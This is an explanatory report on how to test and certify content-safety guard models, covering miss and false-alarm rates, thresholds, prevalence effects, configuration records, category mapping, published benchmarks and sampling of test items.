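# Certificates and Benchmark Protocols for Content-Safety Guard Models

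## Guard models and what a deployer needs to know about one

A guard model is a classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of an AI system for harmful content. It takes text, or sometimes an image or audio, and returns a verdict, usually "safe" or "unsafe". Many guards also name the category of harm, such as self-harm or weapons. Companies that run chatbots and other products built on large language models (LLMs) place a guard next to the main model, and their software blocks flagged content, logs it or sends it to a human reviewer. All guards miss some harmful content and flag some safe content, and a company that deploys one has to know how often each happens. A certificate is a dated, versioned statement of how a guard performed in a test, with the evidence needed to check it. The test follows a benchmark protocol, a fixed set of rules for test items, running, scoring and reporting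 that lets two testers get the same result.

### Where a guard sits

An input guard reads the user's prompt before the main model does, so it can stop a jailbreak attempt (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) without running the main model. An output guard reads the answer because, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out, an innocent-looking request can produce something harmful. Some products use only one of the two, and some guards score prompt and answer in a single call.

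A guard can be much better at screening prompts than responses, or the reverse, so a single figure for both can be misleading. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared several models, including the Iris guard, while allowing each to flag at most 5% of safe items. Under that limit, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful prompts and 93.2% of harmful responses.

Most guards are separate models, which take extra computing time to run, and checking output can mean holding text back until the check is done. Ant Group's AI security lab has released an alternative called SingProbe, a probe that reads signals inside the main model and scores risk while the answer is being generated. Its overhead during generation was under 0.5% in the developers' own measurements, according to 凤凰网's *蚂蚁开源大模型安全内生护栏SingProbe Infra，已适配29个主流开源模型* (2026). Such a probe depends on the model it reads, so its test results apply only to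 that combination of probe and model.

### From a score to a decision

A guard's verdict normally comes from a score, a number that rises with the guard's estimate of harm. The software flags an item if its score is at or above a set value, called the threshold. Many guards are LLMs that give their verdict as the first word they generate, "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guards adapted to a local linguistic context, recovers a score from the probability that the model assigns to that first word. Software that takes the more likely of the two words is in effect using a threshold of one half, even if nobody chose that value for the product.

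Some interfaces don't return the guard's score. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a wrapper for Meta's guard of that name that returns the verdict and the codes of the violated categories but leaves the score field empty. Anyone using the guard through that wrapper therefore can't adjust a score threshold.

Moving a threshold trades one kind of error for the other. When the limit on flagged safe items rose from 5% to 10%, Iris caught 88.6% of harmful requests, ten points more than before. If a guard gives labels instead of a usable score, choosing which labels count as a flag has the same effect, which can be large. Alibaba's Qwen Guard has a third label, "controversial". Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guards and counted that label as unsafe. Qwen Guard then caught 84.0% of the unsafe items and ranked first.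 If they had counted the label as safe, the same outputs would have caught 46.8% and ranked tenth.

### The error rates and the figures built on them

Two rates describe a guard at a given threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the guard lets through. Papers often call it the false-negative rate, or report its complement, recall, which is the share of harmful items caught. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of benign items that the guard flags. The two rates at the threshold in use make up the guard's operating point. Papers commonly fix one rate and report the other. For example, *ExpGuard* (2026), which covers a guard for specialised domains, reports a recall of 86.2% on prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is a miss rate of 13.8%.

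Prevalence is the share of traffic that is harmful. It belongs to the traffic and has nothing to do with the guard, yet several popular measures depend on it:

- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), and it is high only when both are.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one (ties count half), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on prevalence or threshold, which makes it useful for comparing models. It is a rather weak guide to deployment, though, because it averages over thresholds that no product could use. The Iris paper therefore also reports a partial area, restricted to false-alarm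 rates of 10% or less.

Accuracy doesn't show whether a guard mostly flags benign content or misses harmful content, even when the test set is half harmful and half benign. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose LLMs as moderators on such a set. Google's Gemma-2-9B reached 82.7% accuracy and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini reached 84.7%, but Gemma flagged 27% of the benign items and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flagged 6% of the benign items and missed 25% of the harmful ones. A children's homework helper would want the model that misses less harmful content, while a forum for crime novelists would want the one that flags less benign content.

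### The same guard on a benchmark and in traffic

Suppose a product handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are harmful and 995,000 are benign. A guard with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 2% catches 4,500 of the harmful messages and lets 500 through. It also flags 19,900 benign messages. Of its 24,400 flags, 4,500 are correct, so its precision is about 18%.

On a balanced benchmark of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign items, the same guard catches 4,500 of the harmful items and raises only 100 false alarms, so about 98% of its flags are correct.

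The general formula, which *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) uses for detectors of AI-generated images, is

precision = p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f)

where p is the prevalence, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. With m at 10% and f at 2% throughout:

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18% | 0.31 |
| 1% | 31% | 0.46 |
| 7% | 77% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 98% | 0.94 |

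The 0.5% prevalence is an assumption, and real products have different rates. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, a public dataset from a chatbot demonstration, are toxic, so the table has a row for it. Accuracy is not a useful measure at low prevalence, because a guard that never flagged anything would get 99.5% of the million messages right, while the guard in the example gets 98.0%.

When harm is rare, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Halving the miss rate in the example, to 5%, raises precision only from 18% to 19%, while halving the false-alarm rate raises it to 31%. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A false-alarm rate of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails to analysts every day, and a rate of 1.5% sends about 750, yet that half-point difference is easy to overlook in a balanced test.

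Prevalence can change which guard ranks best, depending on the measure. A ranking by precision is the same on the benchmark and in traffic, because precision rises with the ratio of the catch rate to the false-alarm rate, and prevalence does not affect that ratio. *HALLMARK* (2026), on tools that check citations for fabricated references, finds this too, although at a prevalence of 2% one of its tools raises about 24 false alarms in every 25 flags. A ranking by F1, however, can reverse. For example, a second guard with miss and false-alarm rates of 5% each beats the first on the balanced benchmark, with an F1 of 0.95 against 0.94. In the million messages, it flags 49,750 benign ones, and its F1 is 0.16 against the first guard's 0.31. A deployer who chose it from the balanced leaderboard would get 250 more catches but two and a half times as many false alarms.

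### What a deployer has to ask

The example uses three numbers, and each leaves further questions open. The most obvious is which errors the guard makes. Misses and false alarms harm different people in different ways, so a deployer needs a separate rate for each.

The 10% miss rate is also an average over categories of harm. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen Guard caught 98% of the violent items and 73% of the threats. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent items and 12% of the profane ones. Profanity is not among the 14 hazard categories that Llama Guard's developers trained it on, so some of that gap reflects a mismatch between the test's policy and the guard's, but a product that relies on Llama Guard to keep out profanity will still let most of it through.

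A deployer also needs to know the threshold at which a guard's error rates were measured, because those rates do not describe the guard at another threshold. The Qwen Guard case shows how much a seemingly minor decision rule can matter.

A guard's false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of benign messages it receives, because some are much harder to classify than others. Mozilla.ai's page lists a false-alarm rate of 2.8% for Llama Guard on XSTest and 12.6% on OR-Bench. Both sets consist largely of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. On the example's 995,000 benign messages, these rates would produce about 28,000 and 125,000 false alarms. A test set with many unsafe items can also overstate the precision a deployer would see. Qwen Guard's precision of 69% comes from a collection in which 54.7% of the items were unsafe, and its false-alarm rate there, calculated from the published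 counts, was about 46%. At that false-alarm rate and a prevalence of 0.5%, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. The rate on ordinary messages would probably be far lower, because all the benign items came from one dataset of web text with automatic toxicity scores and many were near the borderline, but it can't be calculated from this test.

A deployer needs to know the support for each figure, which is the number of labelled items behind it in that category. Two misses in 20 items and 200 misses in 2,000 both give a miss rate of 10%, but at 95% confidence the first result is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 28%, and the second with about 11%. A benchmark with many items in total can still have few in a given category. *Available Guardrails* (2026) separates the question of whether a certificate is valid from the earlier question of whether the data suffice to issue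 one at all for each group that someone wants to report on.

Finally, the 10% and 2% figures describe only one version of the guard. They no longer apply if the developer retrains it or the deployer changes its instructions or threshold.

### Scores, model cards, protocols and certificates

Four kinds of document claim to answer these questions, and people often use one as if it were another.

Mozilla.ai's page lists an F1 score of 0.84 for Llama Guard on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. It lists the dataset's revision as "unspecified" and the threshold as the guard's default. The page covers two sizes of the model but doesn't identify which one produced the score. The score may be correct, but another tester could not be sure of reproducing it.

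A model card is the developer's own description of a model, covering what it is for, how to run it, and usually some scores. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* describes a guard whose main selling point is letting users supply their own safety policy. The developer may never have tested the guard with the policy a deployer supplies.

A benchmark protocol sets out how to test guards and doesn't report how well any of them performed. Hu fixes about 200 items from each of seven public datasets, one prompt for all the general-purpose models, and the output format, so that later models can be tested the same way. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a commercial tester's plan for AI security products, describes its scope, test scenarios, false-positive tests and a procedure for disputes with vendors. Toxic and harmful content is one of its more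 than twenty scenarios, so even a careful protocol may not be detailed enough for someone who needs to know about self-harm in particular.

A certificate reports the results of applying a protocol to one version of one guard. For each category, it gives the two error rates at a named threshold, the support, the date, and the guard's calibration, which is how well its stated probabilities match how often they prove right. Readers should be able to use it to redo the million-message calculation with the prevalence in their own product.

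Testers need to split the labelled items into two separate sets. They use the tuning set to choose thresholds and correct probabilities, and the certification set, which played no part in those choices, to compute the certificate's figures. A threshold chosen on a set of items fits chance features of those items, so error rates computed on the same items tend to look too good. The size of the effect varies. The Iris paper chose its thresholds on the items it scored, then repeated the comparison with cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the unseen part. No model's catch rate moved by more than 1.2 points, but that test had over 1,000 harmful items on each side and only one threshold per side. The effect could be much larger with a separate threshold for each of a dozen categories, some with only a few dozen items.

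### Practice in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models commercially and ran its guard tests in partnership with NVIDIA, wrote that there is "no common standard" for evaluating guard models. There are many candidates. *CircleGuardBench*, for example, has "New Standard" in its title. NSS Labs, which tests security products, announced a programme because, it said, nobody had yet independently validated AI guardrail products through standardised testing. Its tests follow each product's publicly documented features, which is fair to vendors but means that two products may not be given the same tests.

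Certificates do exist in China. In November 2026 the security company Venustech announced that its AI gateway had passed tests at the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security and received an "enhanced" level certificate for LLM guardrail products under a 2026 technical specification (中华网, *权威认可！启明星辰集团AI安全网关获大模型安全防护围栏产品（增强级）认证*, 2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, awards graded certificates. One, announced by the company Shumei, covers moderation of text, images, audio and video and five other abilities, including attack blocking and support for human review (中华网, *数美科技通过中国信通院多模态大模型安全审核能力评测*, 2026). Another covers seven areas of guardrails around AI agents, and Shumei reported receiving the top grade (中华网, *数美科技通过信通院智能体安全护栏能力评估，获评卓越级*, 2026). *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in political scientist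 Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, independently describes CAICT's wider testing programme as ending in certificates and public results, and notes that most of CAICT's earlier reported results were anonymised.

These schemes are in use and have real testing bodies behind them. The three announcements, all from the companies themselves, give a grade or a pass and the areas tested, but no miss rate or false-alarm rate for any category. The test reports may contain such figures, but a buyer who sees only the grade cannot work out how many of the 24,400 flags would be right. No public scheme is known to certify a guard's error rates for each category, along with the support for each rate. The components of such a certificate exist in statistical papers, current benchmarks and the testing of related products, but combining them into a certificate is still a proposal.

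## Fixing what is being certified and how it is run

Such a certificate first describes exactly which guard the tester ran. Error rates depend on a guard's instructions and threshold as well as its weights, so the certificate applies not to a model name but to a whole configuration, which includes everything that affects whether an item gets flagged.

Published evaluations often leave these details out, which can make it impossible to tell why two papers report different results for the same model name on the same benchmark. Ghaderi (2026) examined this problem in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scoring twelve well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they disclosed the benchmark's identity, the software around the model, the inference settings, the cost and the breakdown of failures. The eight papers on AI agents averaged 0.38, and the four on older,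 static benchmarks averaged 0.66. One person did the scoring in a single pass and none of the papers is about guards, so the figures are only a rough indication of how guard developers would score.

### The configuration record

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It completed a best-practice document for outside evaluators in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute. The network asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, and all settings, including prompt templates and scoring rules. The table below adapts that list to guards. The entries for policy text, category list, threshold and unreadable outputs are proposals,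 because the network wrote its document mainly for tests of model capabilities.

| Item | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| Weights | Model name, revision, and a hash of each weight file |
| Numerical precision | For example 16-bit, or quantised to 8 or 4 bits |
| Serving | Software and version, hardware; for a hosted service, the provider and the dates of the calls |
| Prompt template | Full text, including any slot left empty |
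| Policy text | Full text and its hash |
| Category list | Codes, names and definitions |
| Unit judged | Prompt, response, response in context, or whole conversation |
| Languages | Those of the test items, and those the developer documents |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, sampling limits, reasoning on or off |
| Length limits | Largest input and output, and what happens to longer text |
| Threshold | The value for each category, and how the software computes the score |
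| Failures | What the software does with unreadable outputs and timeouts |

A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. Anyone who downloads the weights later can compute the hash again and compare. Proving that a live service runs those weights is harder and requires outside verification. Nobody outside OpenAI can hash the weights of its hosted moderation model, omni-moderation. A certificate for a hosted guard has to identify the model by the provider's name for it and the test dates. That makes the certificate weaker, because the provider could change the model without changing the name.

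Precision needs its own entry because quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits to save memory, can change a model's behaviour. The network lists quantisation, bugs in serving software and badly configured chat templates among the faults that can degrade a model without being obvious in the overall results. It advises running a few items first, comparing the results with the developer's published scores, and investigating any large gap.

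Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model choose its most likely next word every time, but it doesn't make the outputs perfectly repeatable. One reason, according to the network, is that a provider may process requests in batches, which can affect the result. For a guard, this matters most for items whose score is close to the threshold. A tester can measure the effect by running the whole test several times and reporting the share of items whose verdict changed. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends repeated runs, based on a study in which 14 models working as agents each attempted every task five times. Agents frequently got different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. A guard that returns one word should vary much less than an agent that takes many steps, and repeating its test is also cheaper.

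Whether a guard judges the prompt or the response can depend on how the deployer calls it. With Mozilla.ai's wrapper for *Llama Guard*, a call that contains only a prompt gets a verdict on the prompt, and a call that adds a response gets a verdict on the response in the context of that prompt. A certificate needs separate lines for these two cases and for each language. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 for moderation in English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. A result from English items is weak evidence about Thai and even weaker evidence about Polish, which is not one of those languages.

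The record should also state whether the tester ran the guard alone or inside a product. The checklist in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) asks benchmark developers to make this distinction. A product may truncate long messages or apply a keyword filter before the guard runs. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) recommends testing deployed interfaces as well as the programming interfaces behind them. For a guard, that could mean sending a sample of the test items through the product and counting how many verdicts differ from those of the guard alone.

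### Outputs that the software cannot read

A guard built on an LLM generates text that other software has to turn into a verdict, but sometimes the software can't. A guard that reasons before it answers may reach its output limit before giving a verdict, and a general-purpose LLM used as a guard may refuse to discuss a harmful item.

Mozilla.ai's wrapper labels an item unsafe if the guard model's output contains the word "unsafe", and safe otherwise. An empty output, a refusal or half a sentence of reasoning will usually count as safe, while an output containing "not unsafe" would count as unsafe.

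The rule can matter as much as the choice of model. Suppose a guard is run on 1,000 harmful items and 1,000 benign ones. It flags 900 of the harmful items, passes 80 and produces unreadable output for 20. It flags 20 of the benign items, passes 970 and produces unreadable output for 10.

| What happens to unreadable outputs | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The software passes them as safe | 10.0% | 2.0% |
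| The software flags them | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| The tester drops them from the count | 8.2% | 2.0% |

Dropping unreadable outputs from the results gives a pair of rates that a product could not achieve by always blocking or always allowing the affected messages, because live software has to handle every message. The tester should apply the deployed software's rule for unreadable outputs and report their number separately for harmful and benign items.

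### Category lists that do not match

A certificate gives error rates for each category of harm, but developers use different categories. The wrapper's version of Llama Guard uses 14 hazard categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard uses 23, including profanity, political misinformation and "needs caution".

Even the category codes are unsafe to compare across guard models. S14 is code interpreter abuse in Llama Guard and "other" in NVIDIA's list of 23. A second NVIDIA guard, Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, has a list of 22 that omits "other", so each later category has a code one lower. S16 is fraud in the longer list and malware in the shorter one. A tester who stored only the codes could report one NVIDIA guard's malware results under the other's fraud category.

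The remedy is a mapping table, which the tester writes and dates before running the guard. Suppose the test items carry labels from NVIDIA's list of 23 and the guard is Llama Guard 3. Part of the table might look like this:

| Label on the test item | Llama Guard 3 category | Relation | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| S6 Suicide and self-harm | S11 Suicide and self-harm | Close match | Report under self-harm |
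| S7 Sexual (minor) | S4 Child sexual exploitation | Close match | Report under child sexual exploitation |
| S4 Guns and illegal weapons | S2 Non-violent crimes; S9 Indiscriminate weapons | Split | Relabel item by item |
| S19 Political, misinformation, conspiracy | S13 Elections | Broader than the guard's category | Report election items; move the rest to a separate line |
| S12 Profanity | None | No counterpart | Separate line, "outside documented policy" |
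| None | S14 Code interpreter abuse | No test items | Report "not tested" |

The weapons row shows why definitions matter more than names. Meta defines its indiscriminate weapons category as chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, and puts the making of unregulated firearms under non-violent crimes. A tester who matched categories by the word "weapons" would put most of the gun items in the wrong category.

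The choice of mapping can change a miss rate substantially. Suppose 100 items carry NVIDIA's political label and 30 of them are about elections. If a guard catches 27 of the election items and 14 of the other 70, its miss rate is 10% on the election items alone and 59% on the whole group. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), which studied why benchmarks for harm disagree, recommends that developers set their protocols in advance and run sensitivity analyses for claims that depend on the configuration. For a doubtful row in the mapping table, that means publishing the miss rate under both plausible mappings.

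For benchmark items with no counterpart in the guard's documented policy, reporting results on a separate line is fair to the developer and still shows the deployer that, for instance, most profanity will get through. The tester should leave that line out of any average over the guard's own categories. Counting these items as misses makes the guard look bad at a job its developer never gave it, and deleting them hides a gap from a deployer who may need that category. Counting them as benign is worse, since the guard would then be penalised for catching them.

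Flagging an item and naming its category are different abilities, so a certificate needs a figure for each. If a guard flags 180 of 200 self-harm items but labels only 150 of them as self-harm, its miss rate is 10% and it names the correct category for 83% of the items it flags. The miss rate is enough for a product that blocks everything flagged, but a product that shows users a crisis line when the guard reports self-harm also needs the category figure, because the crisis line would not appear for 50 of the 200 items.

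### Policies supplied at run time

Some guards have no fixed category list. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy as its system prompt (the instructions given to an LLM before the user's text) and reasons about whether each item complies with it. IBM's Granite Guardian takes a criterion in a marked block after the text it judges, and answers yes or no. Google's ShieldGemma takes a guideline with each request, although Google advertises only four policy categories for it.

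Artificial Analysis had to write separate policies for Granite Guardian, gpt-oss-safeguard and ShieldGemma before comparing them, and the policies differ. Granite Guardian's policy includes jailbreak attempts, which the other two don't mention. The gpt-oss-safeguard policy covers sexual content involving minors and exploitative sexual content, while ShieldGemma's doesn't mention sexual content. Any difference in the guards' scores therefore reflects both the guards and their policies. ShieldGemma's policy also covers more than the four categories advertised for the model. Artificial Analysis discloses this and says it makes the task "broader, not easier". A certificate would list results for the extra categories on the line for tests outside the documented policy.

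One example in the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard classes a request for a steamy romance scene between consenting adults as safe, whereas NVIDIA's list has a general "sexual" category. Letting that prompt through could therefore be correct for one guard and a miss for the other. The gpt-oss-safeguard policy's wording can also affect whether software can read the output. Its examples end in 1 or 0, but its final instruction asks for a label in JSON, a structured text format, so a guard that copied the examples would answer in the wrong format.

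A change to the policy text should create a new certified object, with its own hash and figures. Suppose a deployer adds a sentence that allows violence in crime fiction. False alarms on novelists should fall, but some real threats written as fiction may get through. The edit could also affect other categories, because the model reads the policy as a whole. The Princeton researchers found that agents could fail when an instruction was reworded without a change in meaning. Guards may have the same weakness, although the size of the effect could be quite different.

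This rule requires a new test after every edit to the policy, even a corrected typo, which a team that edits its policy every week might find impractical. But the work involved depends on the edit. If the new wording means the same as the old, the test items keep their labels and can be rerun automatically. If the edit changes what the policy forbids, some of the correct labels change too. For example, a new ban on gambling advice makes some benign items harmful, and people have to relabel those items before any rate is meaningful.

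A developer can still certify a guard of this kind under a published reference policy. A good result would be a reason to try the guard, but deployers would still not know its error rates under their own policies. Results under several very different policies would show how well the guard adapts, and Artificial Analysis says future benchmarks should test this.

### The Artificial Analysis comparison as a worked protocol

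The comparison that produced those policies is a useful example of a published protocol. Artificial Analysis gave every guard the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. WildGuardTest supplied 1,699 prompts, some synthetic and some human-written, ToxicChat supplied 5,083, and XSTest supplied 450, of which 250 were safe. Artificial Analysis dropped items without usable labels when loading the data.

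It ran each guard as the guard's developers document, in one of four ways:

- **Native:** the prompt goes through the guard's own chat template or moderation service, with nothing added. Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and omni-moderation are in this group.
- **Vendor template:** the tester pastes the prompt into a template that the developer has published, as with WildGuard and two of NVIDIA's guards.
- **Supplied policy:** the tester writes one broad policy and uses it unchanged on all three datasets.
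- **Tester's own prompt:** two general-purpose gpt-oss models receive a short classification instruction. Artificial Analysis calls these results exploratory.

No prompt contained dataset names, correct labels or hints about a dataset's categories. Guards that can answer with or without reasoning have a separate row for each mode, because the object being certified is the configuration. The temperature was 0 for every model that accepts the setting, and each model had its own limit on output length. Software converted all answers to "safe" or "unsafe".

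The headline score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on three datasets. This keeps ToxicChat, which supplies 70% of the prompts, from dominating the result, but it gives each XSTest prompt roughly eleven times the influence of a ToxicChat prompt. Harmful prompts also make up about 7% of ToxicChat and 44% of XSTest, so a guard with the same error rates on both would get a higher F1 on XSTest. Because of this weighting and mix of prompts, the average doesn't measure performance on traffic that a product would receive.

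Artificial Analysis presents the models' scores in interactive charts and concludes that no single guard is best for every product. The charts also show recall and specificity (the share of safe content that a guard allows) for each dataset. These are more useful for a certificate than the headline score, because subtracting each from 1 gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, respectively.

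The comparison covers prompts only. Where a template had a slot for the chatbot's response, the testers left it empty, even for guards designed to judge both. Granite Guardian's scoring instructions refer to "the last assistant's text", and it is unknown how the missing text affected its answers. The testers also reduced every answer to one of two labels, which removed the categories and scores that some guards return, so there are no per-category or calibration figures. The published method doesn't include hashes of the weights, their numerical precision or a rule for unreadable outputs. Another tester could repeat most of the work but might get slightly different numbers without being able to explain why.

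NVIDIA, the project's partner, makes several of the guards being tested. Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently. The full prompts and datasets are public, so sceptics can rerun the open models, which is better protection than an assurance. But a rerun would not show whether the choice of datasets happened to favour one developer.

### Measuring latency

Artificial Analysis measured latency, the delay a guard adds, separately from accuracy. It used a fixed set of 450 prompts, 150 from each dataset, chosen to cover both labels and a range of lengths. After 20 warm-up requests that did not count, it sent each model one request at a time and measured the time until the response was complete. It kept the prompts and output limits from the accuracy test so that each guard's speed and accuracy results came from the same configuration. Otherwise, a guard's speed could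 be measured with reasoning off and its accuracy with reasoning on.

They timed most models on the machine running them, which used NVIDIA B200-class GPUs. They timed omni-moderation through OpenAI's public service, so its figure includes network delay and any delay from OpenAI's load at the time, and isn't directly comparable with the others. They also sent requests one at a time, which keeps the load on a guard low, so a product with hundreds of simultaneous users will see longer delays.

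A latency entry in a certificate needs to state the hardware, the serving software, the number of simultaneous requests, the text lengths, and when timing starts and stops. It should give the median and a high percentile, such as the delay that 99% of requests stay under, because an average can hide a few very slow calls. A slow call can cause a miss if the product stops waiting after a fixed time and lets the message through. If this happens to 1% of harmful messages regardless of content, a miss rate of 10% becomes 10.9%.

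### Official guidance and how far it fits

The most detailed official guidance in the United States is a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a June proposal for reporting evaluations, cites it as an initial public draft, the network's July document links to the draft version, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, introduces another initial draft, with comments open until 22 February. A certificate can follow AI 800-2 voluntarily, but a claim to "comply with the NIST standard" would be wrong.

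NIST's draft has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Most of this applies to guards, where defining what the test measures means specifying the categories and the unit judged. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft also recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark tested. The network also suggests practices such as numbering each version of a test, keeping complete logs, and trying a small run before the full one.

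The draft, as quoted in the Princeton comment, warns that the statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format. A confidence interval computed from the test items accounts for chance in which items were selected, but not for how the results would change with a different prompt template. This is another reason to attach every figure to one configuration.

Some of the network's advice needs changing. It also recommends keeping tuning items separate from final ones, but it suggests putting 70–80% of the items in the tuning set and 20–30% in the final set. If a category has 200 harmful items, that leaves 40 to 60 for the certificate, too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a guard with one threshold per category can usually be tuned on a smaller share. Elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to bring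 out a model's best performance, is also risky here. A developer may use it to design the guard, but the certificate has to describe the settings the deployer will run.

The draft encourages evaluators to release transcripts, and the Princeton researchers strongly support this. For guards, releasing full transcripts would publish harmful text and reveal any hidden test set. Evaluators could instead release each item's number, correct label, score and verdict, and show the text only to an auditor.

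Other parts are of little use for guards. Advice on LLM judges, which grade open-ended answers, is unnecessary when software compares a verdict with a fixed label. Precautions against models that search the internet for answers don't matter for a classifier without tools. But the network leaves adversarial tests of safeguards out of its scope, and resistance to jailbreaks is a large part of what many guards are for. Smith reports that the NIST draft describes benchmarks as less suitable for subjective tasks. A guard test is partly subjective because the labels record somebody's judgement about what the policy forbids, even though checking verdicts against them is mechanical. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a small organisation, asked NIST to address evaluation for certification directly.

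## Choosing and labelling the test items

Error rates depend on the test items even when the configuration is fixed, so a certificate also has to record where the items came from and who labelled them. Most of the steps below are established practice in survey sampling or guard benchmarks, but combining them for a certificate is a proposal.

1. Sample the product's traffic at random, with a known chance of selection for every message.
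2. Add rare harms, by sampling risky traffic more heavily and then, if necessary, by writing new items.
3. Add benign items that resemble the harmful ones, separately for each category.
4. Have several people label every item under a written policy, without seeing the guard's verdict.
5. Remove duplicates and items that the guard saw in training, then split the rest into a tuning set and a certification set.

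### Sampling traffic and adding rare harms

For the product with a million messages and a prevalence of 0.5%, a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about 50 harmful ones. If a tenth of those concerned self-harm, the tester would pay for 10,000 labels and get five self-harm items.

Sampling risky messages more heavily solves much of this problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest does this. Each post's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. A small constant added to the score keeps low-risk posts eligible. With the same labelling budget, using the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample 6- to 11-fold in three policy areas.

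The sample no longer looks like the traffic, but the tester can correct for that by giving each item a weight of 1/q, where q is its chance of selection. *PinSieve* (2026), on a system that sorts content by quality, estimates a miss rate this way:

miss rate = (sum of 1/q over harmful items that the guard passed) / (sum of 1/q over all harmful items in the sample)

Suppose a tester divides the million messages by risk score and labels 5,000 from each group.

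| Group | Messages | Labelled | Weight | Harmful items found | Missed by the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk score | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 400 | 20 |
| Low risk score | 950,000 | 5,000 | 190 | 5 | 3 |

The unweighted miss rate is 23 out of 405, or 5.7%. Weighting raises it to 770 out of 4,950, or 15.6%, because each miss in the low-risk group stands for 190 messages. A tester who didn't record the chances of selection would have to publish the unweighted figure, which is too low by a factor of nearly three.

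The weighted figure is unbiased but imprecise, because it depends heavily on five items. Too much oversampling can also widen the confidence interval. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling by risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%, but sampling by the fourth power of the score made it 2.9 times wider than sampling by the score itself. Labelling only the messages that the guard flagged would be worse still, because that sample would contain no misses.

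Some harms are so rare that even risky traffic contains too few examples, and a developer who sells a guard to many companies may have no traffic to sample. The tester then has to borrow items from public datasets or write them. Written items are not drawn from traffic, so the tester cannot weight them to represent it, and the certificate should report them separately. A deployer can still estimate the miss rate for its own product by weighting each category's miss rate by that category's share of the product's harmful content. If a guard misses 5% of harassment and 20% of self-harm, it misses 12.5% of a test set divided equally between them, but only 8% in a product where harassment makes up four fifths of the harmful content. This estimate assumes that the written items are about as hard as real ones, which a tester can check roughly by comparing the two in categories where traffic contains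 a few examples.

Each item therefore needs its own record:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Origin | Traffic, public dataset or written for the test, with the date |
| Chance of selection | The value of q, left blank for written items |
| Role | Harmful, ordinary benign, or benign but resembling a named category |
| Labels | Every annotator's vote, the final label and the policy version |
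| Group | A shared number for duplicates, translations and matched pairs |
| Split | Tuning set or certification set |

### Benign items that resemble harmful ones

A near-miss benign item is a harmless item that shares its topic or wording with a harmful one. XSTest, for instance, includes prompts that use "kill" to mean ending a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard, Arbiter, flagged 4.8% of XSTest's benign prompts. The British communications regulator Ofcom has proposed including such "near-neighbour" items in tests of technology that detects terrorism and child sexual abuse material. It gives religious content as a possible near-neighbour of terrorist content.

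A tester needs ordinary benign messages to measure how many false alarms a product will have overall, and near-misses to find out who will be affected. A certificate needs to report the two false-alarm rates separately, because an average would depend mainly on how many near-misses the tester chose to write.

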